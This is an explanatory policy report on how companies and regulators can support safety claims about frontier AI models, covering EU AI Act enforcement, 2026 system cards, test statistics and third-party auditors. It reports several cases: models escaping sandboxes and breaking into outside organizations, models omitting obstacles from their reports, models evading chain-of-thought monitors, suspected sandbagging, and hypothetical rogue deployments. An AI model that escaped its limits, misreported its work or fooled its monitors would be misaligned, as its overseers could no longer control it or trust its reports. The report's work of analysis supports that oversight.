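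The postponement of the high-risk rules did not change the rules for general-purpose models, and the AI Office's powers took effect on schedule on August 2, 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In a question-and-answer page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, European Commission officials described informal "technical compliance dialogues" as their first choice and said the formal powers were available if talks fail. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an AI Office official had complained in March that larger companies were hesitant to share information.

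The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* noted that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in October that about ten companies had received questions on safety, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Others received questions about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked how developers prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they act on outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release.

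A complete model report should already describe the evaluators' access, so the Commission's question suggests that some recipients had not sent one, or that what they sent had not satisfied the AI Office. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

The more serious inquiry concerns models that escaped during testing. An Anthropic model had broken into three outside organizations, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

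On November 6 the Commission sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that both had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. A signature would not have solved that problem, because an officer could honestly have sworn to an incomplete list.

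The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* on December 4. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. No fine under the rules for general-purpose models has become public.

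Any case must overcome an argument about the Act's scope. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told Euronews that this exclusion covers the escapes. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, have also warned of this gap. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the Act applies "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

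The Commission has some support in the text, because Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. A court might hold that this covers only models that eventually go on sale. It would then matter whether the escaped models were early versions of a product or experiments that the company never meant to release. The Code applies throughout a model's life, so signatories have promised to manage these risks during development. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, and the Code cannot extend the Act's reach.

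### A voluntary code and confidential reports

Critics point out that companies can decline to sign the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter in 2025. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

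The objection is weaker than it sounds, because Article 55 also binds companies that refuse to sign the Code. Meta must still evaluate its models, reduce their risks, and persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. But a company outside the Code has not promised to send a model report in a standard form, with random samples and an explanation of its choice of evaluators. The AI Office has to ask for each of these, and may have to argue about whether Article 55 requires them.

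Confidentiality is a more serious problem. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive material. The Midas Project was able to accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework because California requires frameworks to be public. In Europe, a watchdog with only a summary might not find a contradiction between a developer's framework and its model report, and an AI Office official with both full documents might not look for one. The Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which may help it know where to look.

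In November, a group of civil society organizations, researchers and members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The letter, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The usual reply is that the AI Office does not have to rely on a model report because it can test the model itself. No US state regulator has a comparable power, and a company that expects an independent test has a good reason to report its own results accurately.

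The reply depends on whether the Office can get the model and has the staff to test it. In May, before its powers took effect, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without securing access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had volunteered access to one of its models. US export control orders then contributed to a months-long delay before the EU could test Mythos, and an EU official admitted to AFP that this could happen again. Since August the Commission can fine a company that refuses access, but a fine would do little good if the company's own government had forbidden it to give access.

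The AI Office has about 125 employees for all its work, and Benifei told AFP that this is nowhere near enough. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Office can hire outside experts and that the Commission is building its own secure test environments.

Even a well-equipped AI Office could not learn everything by testing a released model. Finding that Tarn Hollow's model gave detailed help with a biological weapon would be strong evidence that the company's safety justification was wrong. But if the AI Office found nothing alarming, the company might still have tested the wrong version before release and been lucky. Only the company's logs could show which version it tested, and the AI Office would have to request them under Article 91.

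## What test results can support: reading a 2026 system card as evidence

A complete set of logs shows what a company tested and what happened, but before an officer signs a compliance statement, she also has to decide how much she can claim from those results. System cards are the best public guide to the evidence she would have. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, when it released its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol.

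OpenAI's framework tracks dangerous abilities in three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help build better AI. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the top level, in cybersecurity and "High", one level lower, in the other two.

An officer could sign these ratings without much worry, because the officer would be acknowledging danger rather than denying it. But each rating also requires the company to add safeguards, and vouching that they are adequate is much harder.

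### Biological and chemical misuse

A High rating in biology means that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI rated GPT-5's reasoning model High as a precaution, and said in its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model met this definition. An officer could still have signed "we treat this model as High", because that sentence describes the company's decision.

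Mowshowitz reports that on OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its September predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at the High level and slightly better at the Critical level. Among outsiders, Sequitur Research found large improvements, but two experts thought the new model was weak at devising threats.

SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, has a Virology Capabilities Test made up of difficult questions drawn from research and laboratory work. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61 percent, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the experts' baseline of 21.6 percent, but it scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on molecular biology and on highly specialized knowledge. An officer can infer from the virology score that the model answers such questions better than a typical expert, but not that a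 novice could grow a virus with its help, because the test involves neither a novice nor a laboratory.

SecureBio also tested the safeguards. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio asked the model to help evade that screening. OpenAI had switched off the *classifiers*, separate filters that block dangerous requests, so SecureBio could see whether the model itself would refuse. The model refused only 2.1 percent of the requests, while earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards refused every request throughout.

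SecureBio received the first variants on October 26 and the updated ones on November 6, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. An officer signing a compliance statement would need to know what OpenAI changed between the two sets of variants, and whether it changed anything in those four days.

Anthropic ran an exercise closer to real work with Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Claude Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. On a research task about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 on a research task about rare earths. But graders have never scored any team's report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model did not reach CB-2, the company's second biology threshold. Mowshowitz's *Fable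 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) agreed with the decision but asked what result would have changed it.

OpenAI has an indicative threshold of 80 percent for at least one of its biology tests. An officer can check whether a score is above 80, but a quiz is a poor measure of what a novice could do. Anthropic's exercise is a better measure, but the company's officer could sign only that Anthropic had weighed the results and judged them insufficient. A regulator could check that the company had weighed the results but would have trouble showing that its judgment was wrong.

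### Cyberattack

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in which the company first rated a model Critical, describes what the rating means in practice. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine that became public between June and August 2026. The model succeeded if it made the target computer run instructions chosen by the attacker. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives success rates of 53.5 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.5 percent for Sol and 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

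The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra on software with previously unreported flaws. The model found and exploited several of them, including one that would let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. No model solved Irregular's 15 hardest challenges or broke into a fully protected target.

The successes are much stronger evidence than the failures. One working attack on an unknown flaw proves that the model can make such an attack, however many other attempts failed. The models left fifteen challenges unsolved, but that doesn't prove they would fail with different tools, more time or other instructions. The UK government's AI Security Institute placed the model at the frontier in cybersecurity, while Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz. Both findings can be right if most of Irregular's challenges were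 either solvable by both models or too hard for both.

OpenAI responded to the results by tightening its default restrictions, which somewhat hinders legitimate security researchers. It also reported that both new models were at first less resistant than GPT-6 Astra to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It then adjusted which requests the models refuse. An officer would need test results from after that adjustment to sign a statement that the new safeguards were as strong as the old ones.

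### Loss of control

Of OpenAI's three categories, self-improvement is the closest to loss of control, which has no category of its own. OpenAI tested self-improvement by giving the model tasks such as diagnosing failed experiments and speeding up the training of a small language model. These tasks measure the model's ability to do AI research. OpenAI used separate alignment tests to learn whether the model would exceed its instructions.

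GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. These behaviors could affect the officer's evidence. OpenAI's analysis of threats from self-improvement includes scenarios in which a model alters test code or results, or misleads researchers about an experiment. If AI agents ran the tests or summarized them, the officer should ask which people checked the raw logs.

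After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI announced that the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0 percent. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company added a warning to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

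Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Most of the more than 1,800 scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. An officer could report this improvement but could not say that the model stays in its sandbox, because 3.1 percent of 1,800 scenarios is about 56 escapes.

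### Sentences an officer could sign

The sentences below are invented, but the evidence for them is real.

| Risk | Supported by the results | Goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | "With production safeguards on, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request in SecureBio's screening test." | "GPT-6.2 Astra cannot help anyone to make a biological weapon." |
| Cyberattack | "GPT-6.2 Astra can exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, so we tightened its default restrictions." | "GPT-6.2 Astra cannot break into a fully protected system." |
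| Loss of control | "GPT-6.2 Astra matched GPT-6 Astra on most of our alignment tests but more often failed to report obstacles." | "GPT-6.2 Astra will stay within the limits that its users set." |

The sentences in the middle column report what happened in particular tests or what the company did about it. Those in the right column cover everything the model might do for anyone, so no finite set of tests could establish them.

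A statement that only reported test results would be safe to sign, but it would leave the regulator to work out whether the risk was acceptable. The officer could add the company's conclusion as a judgment, with its reasons: "We consider the remaining biological risk acceptable, because the safeguards refused every request in these tests and we monitor for new jailbreaks." That sentence would be false if the company had reached no such judgment, or had reached it for other reasons. Critics could also see from it which assumption to challenge.

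The officer must also specify which product she means. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. OpenAI planned to offer a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals, but only to a small, separately approved group. A statement about refusals that is true of the public version could be false of the version that approved customers use.

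### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose Tarn Hollow AI, the invented company from the specimen statement, attacks its model's biological filters 300 times and the filters block every attack. Its officer wants to write that the filters do not fail.

If the filters fail in a fraction p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts is (1 − p)^300. Filters that fail in 1 percent of attempts would still produce a perfect record about one time in twenty (0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent). So at 95 percent confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 percent. When a test finds no failures, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

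| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with the result, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1 percent failure rate gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. OpenAI allows for this in one of its jailbreak tests, in which automated attackers adjust their approach after each answer. When the attackers are allowed n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

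The same arithmetic applies to scores that look nearly perfect. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of *indirect prompt injections*, malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads for a user. Its predecessor resisted 96.23 percent, so the failure rate fell to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. But if attempts were independent, an attacker who made about 330 would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

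Independence is often doubtful. If Tarn Hollow's staff had asked 30 questions ten times each, and the model always treated the same question the same way, they would have run only 30 independent trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 9.5 percent. The questions must also resemble those that real attackers would ask. Testing the model with a thousand polite requests for a pathogen recipe would reveal almost nothing about how it would respond to an attacker who splits the request into harmless-looking parts.

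So the officer could sign that the filters held in all 300 attempts. She could add that the failure rate for attacks of this kind is probably below 1 percent, if the attempts were independent. The strength of OpenAI's 0 percent result for GPT-6 Astra also depends on the number of trials. A result of 0 percent from 20 trials would be consistent with a true rate as high as 14 percent, while the same result from 3,000 trials would be consistent with a rate as high as 0.1 percent.

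### What a test record needs

SB 1047 would have required records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the tests. In 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard with a related purpose. It covers chemical and biological tests. Developers can use its template to write their reports, and outsiders can use its criteria to judge whether a report contains enough detail to assess how rigorous a test was. Most of the criteria would be just as useful in cybersecurity.

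| Item | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, with the safeguards that were on | Nobody can match the result to the model on sale |
| Prompts, tools and grading rules | A second team gets a different score and cannot find out why |
| Number of attempts | One lucky answer in 32 passes for reliable knowledge |
| Effort spent drawing out the model's best performance | A careless test makes a dangerous model look safe |
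| Human baseline | A score of 61 percent could be a beginner's or far above an expert's |
| Margin of error | A chance difference passes for progress |
| Dates of training, testing and release | The company may have tested too early, or the model may have seen the answers |

The GPT-6 Astra card reported a score of 61.6 percent on SecureBio's test of specialized biology, but the model had used web search and the models it was compared with had not. OpenAI corrected the figure to 59.2 percent on October 30, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI had released the model on September 3, so an officer filing within SB 1047's 30 days would have signed before the correction. Her mistake would have been honest and small, but she could have caught it by comparing the test settings.

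Different effort settings and missing tasks can distort comparisons between companies' models. In a test of professional work, OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting with Fable 5.2 at its maximum. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reported that the Astra score covered 122 tasks and the Fable score only 113. A claim that one model was safer than another would need to be checked for the same problems.

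If the record gives the number of trials, readers can calculate a margin of error, which is roughly 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n) for a success rate s over n independent trials. In Anthropic's test of whether Mythos 5.2 could rediscover 1,829 published software flaws, the model found 89.6 percent of them, with a margin of about 1.4 points either way. If OpenAI's Chrome test had used 200 attempts per model, the margin would have been about 7 points. GPT-6.2 Astra's 22-point lead over GPT-6 Astra would then be real, but its 3-point lead over Sol could easily be chance.

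Dates matter for those tests too, because both used flaws that were already public. If a model's training data included an article about a flaw, a success might partly reflect memory. That would make the model look more dangerous than it is, so a regulator might tolerate the error. But it would also distort a comparison between an older model and one trained on the article.

A developer cannot publish the whole record. Detailed questions about weapons could help an attacker, and other developers might train their models on the published answers. The public report can give the number and type of questions, the settings and the results, while the developer shares the questions only with people permitted to repeat the test. Following STREAM would make a test easier to judge, but it would not correct an irrelevant test or a threshold that was too high.

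### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security reported that, among recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 most often voiced a suspicion that they were in a test. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

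Suppose a model breaks its limits in 5 percent of tasks that it takes to be real and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 80 percent of the tests, the measured rate will be 1 percent, one-fifth of the true figure. More trials would make the 1 percent estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

The fall from 21 to 3.1 percent in Anthropic's sandbox results may mean that training made the model better behaved, or that the newer model more often guessed that an easily escaped sandbox was a trap. Both could be true, and the total alone is not enough to tell the two effects apart.

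A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not always change its behavior. Researchers can check by comparing the escape rate in runs where the model voiced suspicion with the rate in runs where it did not. If the rates are similar, awareness probably matters less. But this comparison depends on the model writing down its suspicions, and Mowshowitz argues that GPT-6 Astra also recognized tests silently. OpenAI revised its system card to emphasize that it measures only the reasoning about graders and monitors that appears in the chain of thought.

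More realistic tests help because a task copied from ordinary work gives the model fewer clues that it is a test. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also draws on transcripts of internal use, monitoring during training, outside testing and research into the model's internal workings.

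These sources make a conclusion more credible, because a model would have to mislead all of them in the same direction, but they still leave doubt. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". An officer who signs a claim about her model's behavior should state that doubt in the claim.

### Tests that miss what a model can do

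*Elicitation* means drawing out a model's best performance, for example by giving it better tools, more time to reason or several attempts. A tester who does this badly will underestimate the danger. Safeguards can cause the same error, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 biology questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses 30. Its score is 60 percent if refusals count as wrong, 86 percent if the tester leaves them out, and 90 percent if they count as right. Whether the model passes a threshold of 80 percent then depends only on how the tester scores refusals.

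Refusals can lower a model's test score, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model, uses the same weights, or trained parameters, but refuses fewer questions. On one test of biological risk, where refusals earned no credit, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 percent of the questions and scored 63.3 percent. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 percent and scored 78.3 percent. OpenAI had not trained it further, so the extra 15 points came largely from questions that GPT-6 Astra had refused. OpenAI then counted GPT-Rosalind-6's refusals as correct, which raised its score to 85 percent, above the threshold.

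Counting refusals as correct is a sensible precaution because it errs toward overestimating the danger. A more direct remedy is to test a version without safeguards. SecureBio received such a version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 69.8 percent on the screening evasion test, slightly below the 72.8 percent for the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra.

Even with the safeguards removed, a test can understate a model's abilities if the model *sandbags*, or deliberately underperforms. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did this on the biology tests, which would help to explain why Sequitur Research saw large gains and OpenAI did not. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the testers used different tasks and a new model often improves at some tasks and gets worse at others. But OpenAI cannot easily rule out sandbagging by reading the model's reasoning. When it pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform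 and evade the monitors, the model went undetected.

Testers can partly protect themselves by retraining a copy of the model on similar questions, which may recover hidden abilities, or by leaving a safety margin below the threshold. An honest statement from the officer would say that the company's testers did not get the model to do something and describe how hard they tried, rather than claim that the model cannot do it.

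### Versions that change and tests that wear out

Developers keep changing models after testing begins, often for good reasons. OpenAI's updated variant of GPT-6.2 Astra was safer than the one SecureBio first tested, and a rule freezing the model at the start of testing would have prevented that improvement. A better approach is to repeat the affected tests after a change, as SecureBio did, and record which version each result belongs to.

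Models and their system cards can both change after release. OpenAI issued a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an October update to two smaller models it had added to the GPT-6 Astra card in September. The company warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores at launch. An officer who copied an old model's score from a new card might therefore attach it to the wrong version. OpenAI also revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three days in September, including once to correct health scores that came from a misconfigured test, so her statement should identify the edition she read.

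A test can also become too easy to be informative. If two models both score 99 percent, a regulator cannot tell from the scores which is more dangerous or how far either exceeds the test. OpenAI retired two prompt injection tests because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them. GPT-6 Astra then scored 99.99 percent on another test, which measured whether users could override higher-priority instructions.

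High scores on old attacks can be misleading. OpenAI built one set of jailbreak prompts by having attacker models target earlier GPT models, so a newer model might do well only because it had trained against similar attacks. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, and results on those give a better idea of how the model would handle new attacks.

Harder tests reveal differences between models again, but they have drawbacks. OpenAI fills some of its safety tests with conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. An officer could not use a 10 percent error rate on such a test to claim that the model gives one user in ten an unsafe answer. Scores on new tests also cannot be compared with old scores. When OpenAI changed some of its alignment tests, it reran GPT-6 Astra on the new versions so that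 it could compare later models with it.

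## Third-party validators: who they are, what they see and who approves them

An officer who did not run her company's tests may want to cite an outsider who checked them. SB 1047 would have required contact details for anyone she had "relied upon to validate compliance", but it did not define validation. Several kinds of organization now examine frontier developers, and most check something narrower than legal compliance.

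### Who could appear in a statement

Specialist evaluators mostly test models. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks without help, and it also reviews companies' written arguments about risk. Apollo Research, based in London, looks mainly for deception. SecureBio and Irregular, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra, specialize in biology and cybersecurity. An officer could cite any of their findings as evidence of how a model behaved in a test, but not of whether her company reported an incident on time.

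Evaluators sometimes work without the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as partnerships, and its 2025 evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. An evaluator working without the company has no obligations to it but cannot see its internal records.

Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release by agreement with the developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reported that both had found safety problems that developers then fixed. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and the American one has far less. A good result from either is a finding about a model, so an officer who presented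 it as government approval of the release would mislead readers.

An accounting firm is better placed to check whether required steps happened. Its staff know how to choose a sample of records and trace each one to its source, though they would need AI specialists to judge the tests. Accountants also have standard terms for how sure they are. With *reasonable assurance*, the accountant directly states an opinion, such as that the company complied in all material respects. With *limited assurance*, which takes less work, the accountant reports only that they found nothing to suggest the company failed to comply.

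A certifier of management standards checks that a company has the management system a standard requires and uses it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, requires an organization to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks, audit itself and correct problems. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate for this standard. The certificate covers the company's process and not each result, so a company could meet the standard and still test the wrong version of a model.

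| Validator | What it mainly examines | Who approves the validator |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Apollo Research | Models' abilities and behavior; in METR's case, risk reports too | Nobody, apart from the developer that agrees to work with it |
| UK and US government institutes | Models' abilities and safeguards | Their own governments |
| Accounting firm | Records and internal controls | Licensing boards for accountants |
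| ISO/IEC 42001 certifier | The company's management system | National accreditation bodies |

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows most clearly what an outsider can and cannot validate. It examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that a model able to do researchers' work could speed up dangerous research, including research on stronger AI.

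On March 6 Anthropic gave a small METR team an unpublished supplement containing an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating its research, and the questions from a staff survey. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It also drew on METR's earlier review (2026) of the risk of sabotage by the same model. For that review, Anthropic had supplied five redacted passages and answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and the finished review on April 27. The work took a little over seven weeks, though METR did not report how many hours its staff worked on it.

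Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer rule anything out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The key question was whether, with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

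METR thought this answer was far too broad because it covers everything from zero to just under 50 percent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent, which is not very low, they would all still have chosen the most reassuring answer. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance".

METR had other complaints about the survey. Employees were told in the introduction that their answers would help to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Eleven employees gave the most reassuring answer, and five at first gave a more worrying one. Anthropic contacted the five to clarify what they meant but did not contact the eleven. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, but it had only summaries of them.

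Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR (2026) considered this a significant fault in how Anthropic presented its evidence. After Anthropic indicated it would correct the sentence, METR wrote a second version of the review without that criticism and published both in May, so readers can see what METR's review changed.

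METR also disputed the reasoning. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that a model would automate it before fields such as biology. METR considered this likely but wanted an argument for it. A model might also be dangerous well before it could fully replace researchers, because AI progress could still speed up enormously if the model did all the programming and experiments while people only chose the direction.

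Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied largely on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any risky field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

An officer could therefore truthfully write that "METR reviewed our risk report and agreed with its conclusion". Anyone who read only that sentence would think METR had found the report convincing. An official who could call METR would soon learn that it had not, which is the best argument for the contact details in SB 1047. The officer could not honestly cite the review as validating compliance, because METR did not examine whether Anthropic had followed its framework. The review also expressly excluded Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, so the officer could not cite it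 for that model either.

Anthropic and METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the review for sensitive information before publication. It asked for no redactions. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. METR accepted this because the arrangement was still a pilot, and it hopes to remove the veto in future. A veto makes published reviews hard to interpret as a group, since the harshest ones may never appear. In this case, Anthropic allowed a critical review to be published. It had also let METR disclose from the start that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none had followed.

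The review does not mention who paid for it. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR credits donors with supporting its growth. It also acknowledges on its website that AI companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which they sell model use.

Such reviews remain optional. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, may ask for an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not asked for one for the August 2026 edition.

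### Four levels of assurance

When a statement cites an outside review, readers need to know how thorough the review was. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits and help set standards for them, Fortune (2026) reported. The paper he and his colleagues published with the launch proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

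| Level | What the auditor can see | Time and rough cost | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through an ordinary programming interface, the model's written reasoning, a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in records outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
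| AAL-3, high | All models and their internal workings, training data, relevant internal messages, any process or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records from the computing hardware and inspections at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

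Brundage and colleagues consider the costs very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 was immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies agreed on ways to protect their secrets, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, given heavy investment.

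The difference between the first two levels matters for the company that tested its model in March and released a retrained version in April. An AAL-1 auditor would read the company's account of its testing and largely have to believe it. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's tests, sample the logs, and compare the statistical behavior of the tested model with that of the model on sale. Any of these checks could reveal that the company released a different version from the one it tested.

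Even so, the auditor might miss it. If one of the company's 50 test records refers to the wrong version and the auditor picks ten at random, the chance of picking the faulty one is 20 percent. An auditor who began with the biological and cybersecurity tests would do better, so it helps readers if auditors explain how they chose the sample as well as how large it was.

METR's later work has moved some way up this scale. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how their staff used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. As AAL-2 requires, METR assessed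 companies instead of single models, although the assessment covered only one month. METR also stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the redacted material contained nothing important to its conclusions, which gives readers without access a basis for judging the redactions.

The assurance levels should be read with some caution. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, but several of the paper's contributors work at METR, and others at Apollo Research. An assurance level describes only how confident the auditor is in an answer, so even an AAL-4 audit of compliance would not show that a company's promises were adequate.

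An officer who names a validator should therefore give the level and the question. "Pell Street Labs repeated six of our 50 tests on the released model and obtained similar scores" is more useful than "Pell Street Labs validated our compliance", and easier for a regulator to check.

### California's two laws on auditors

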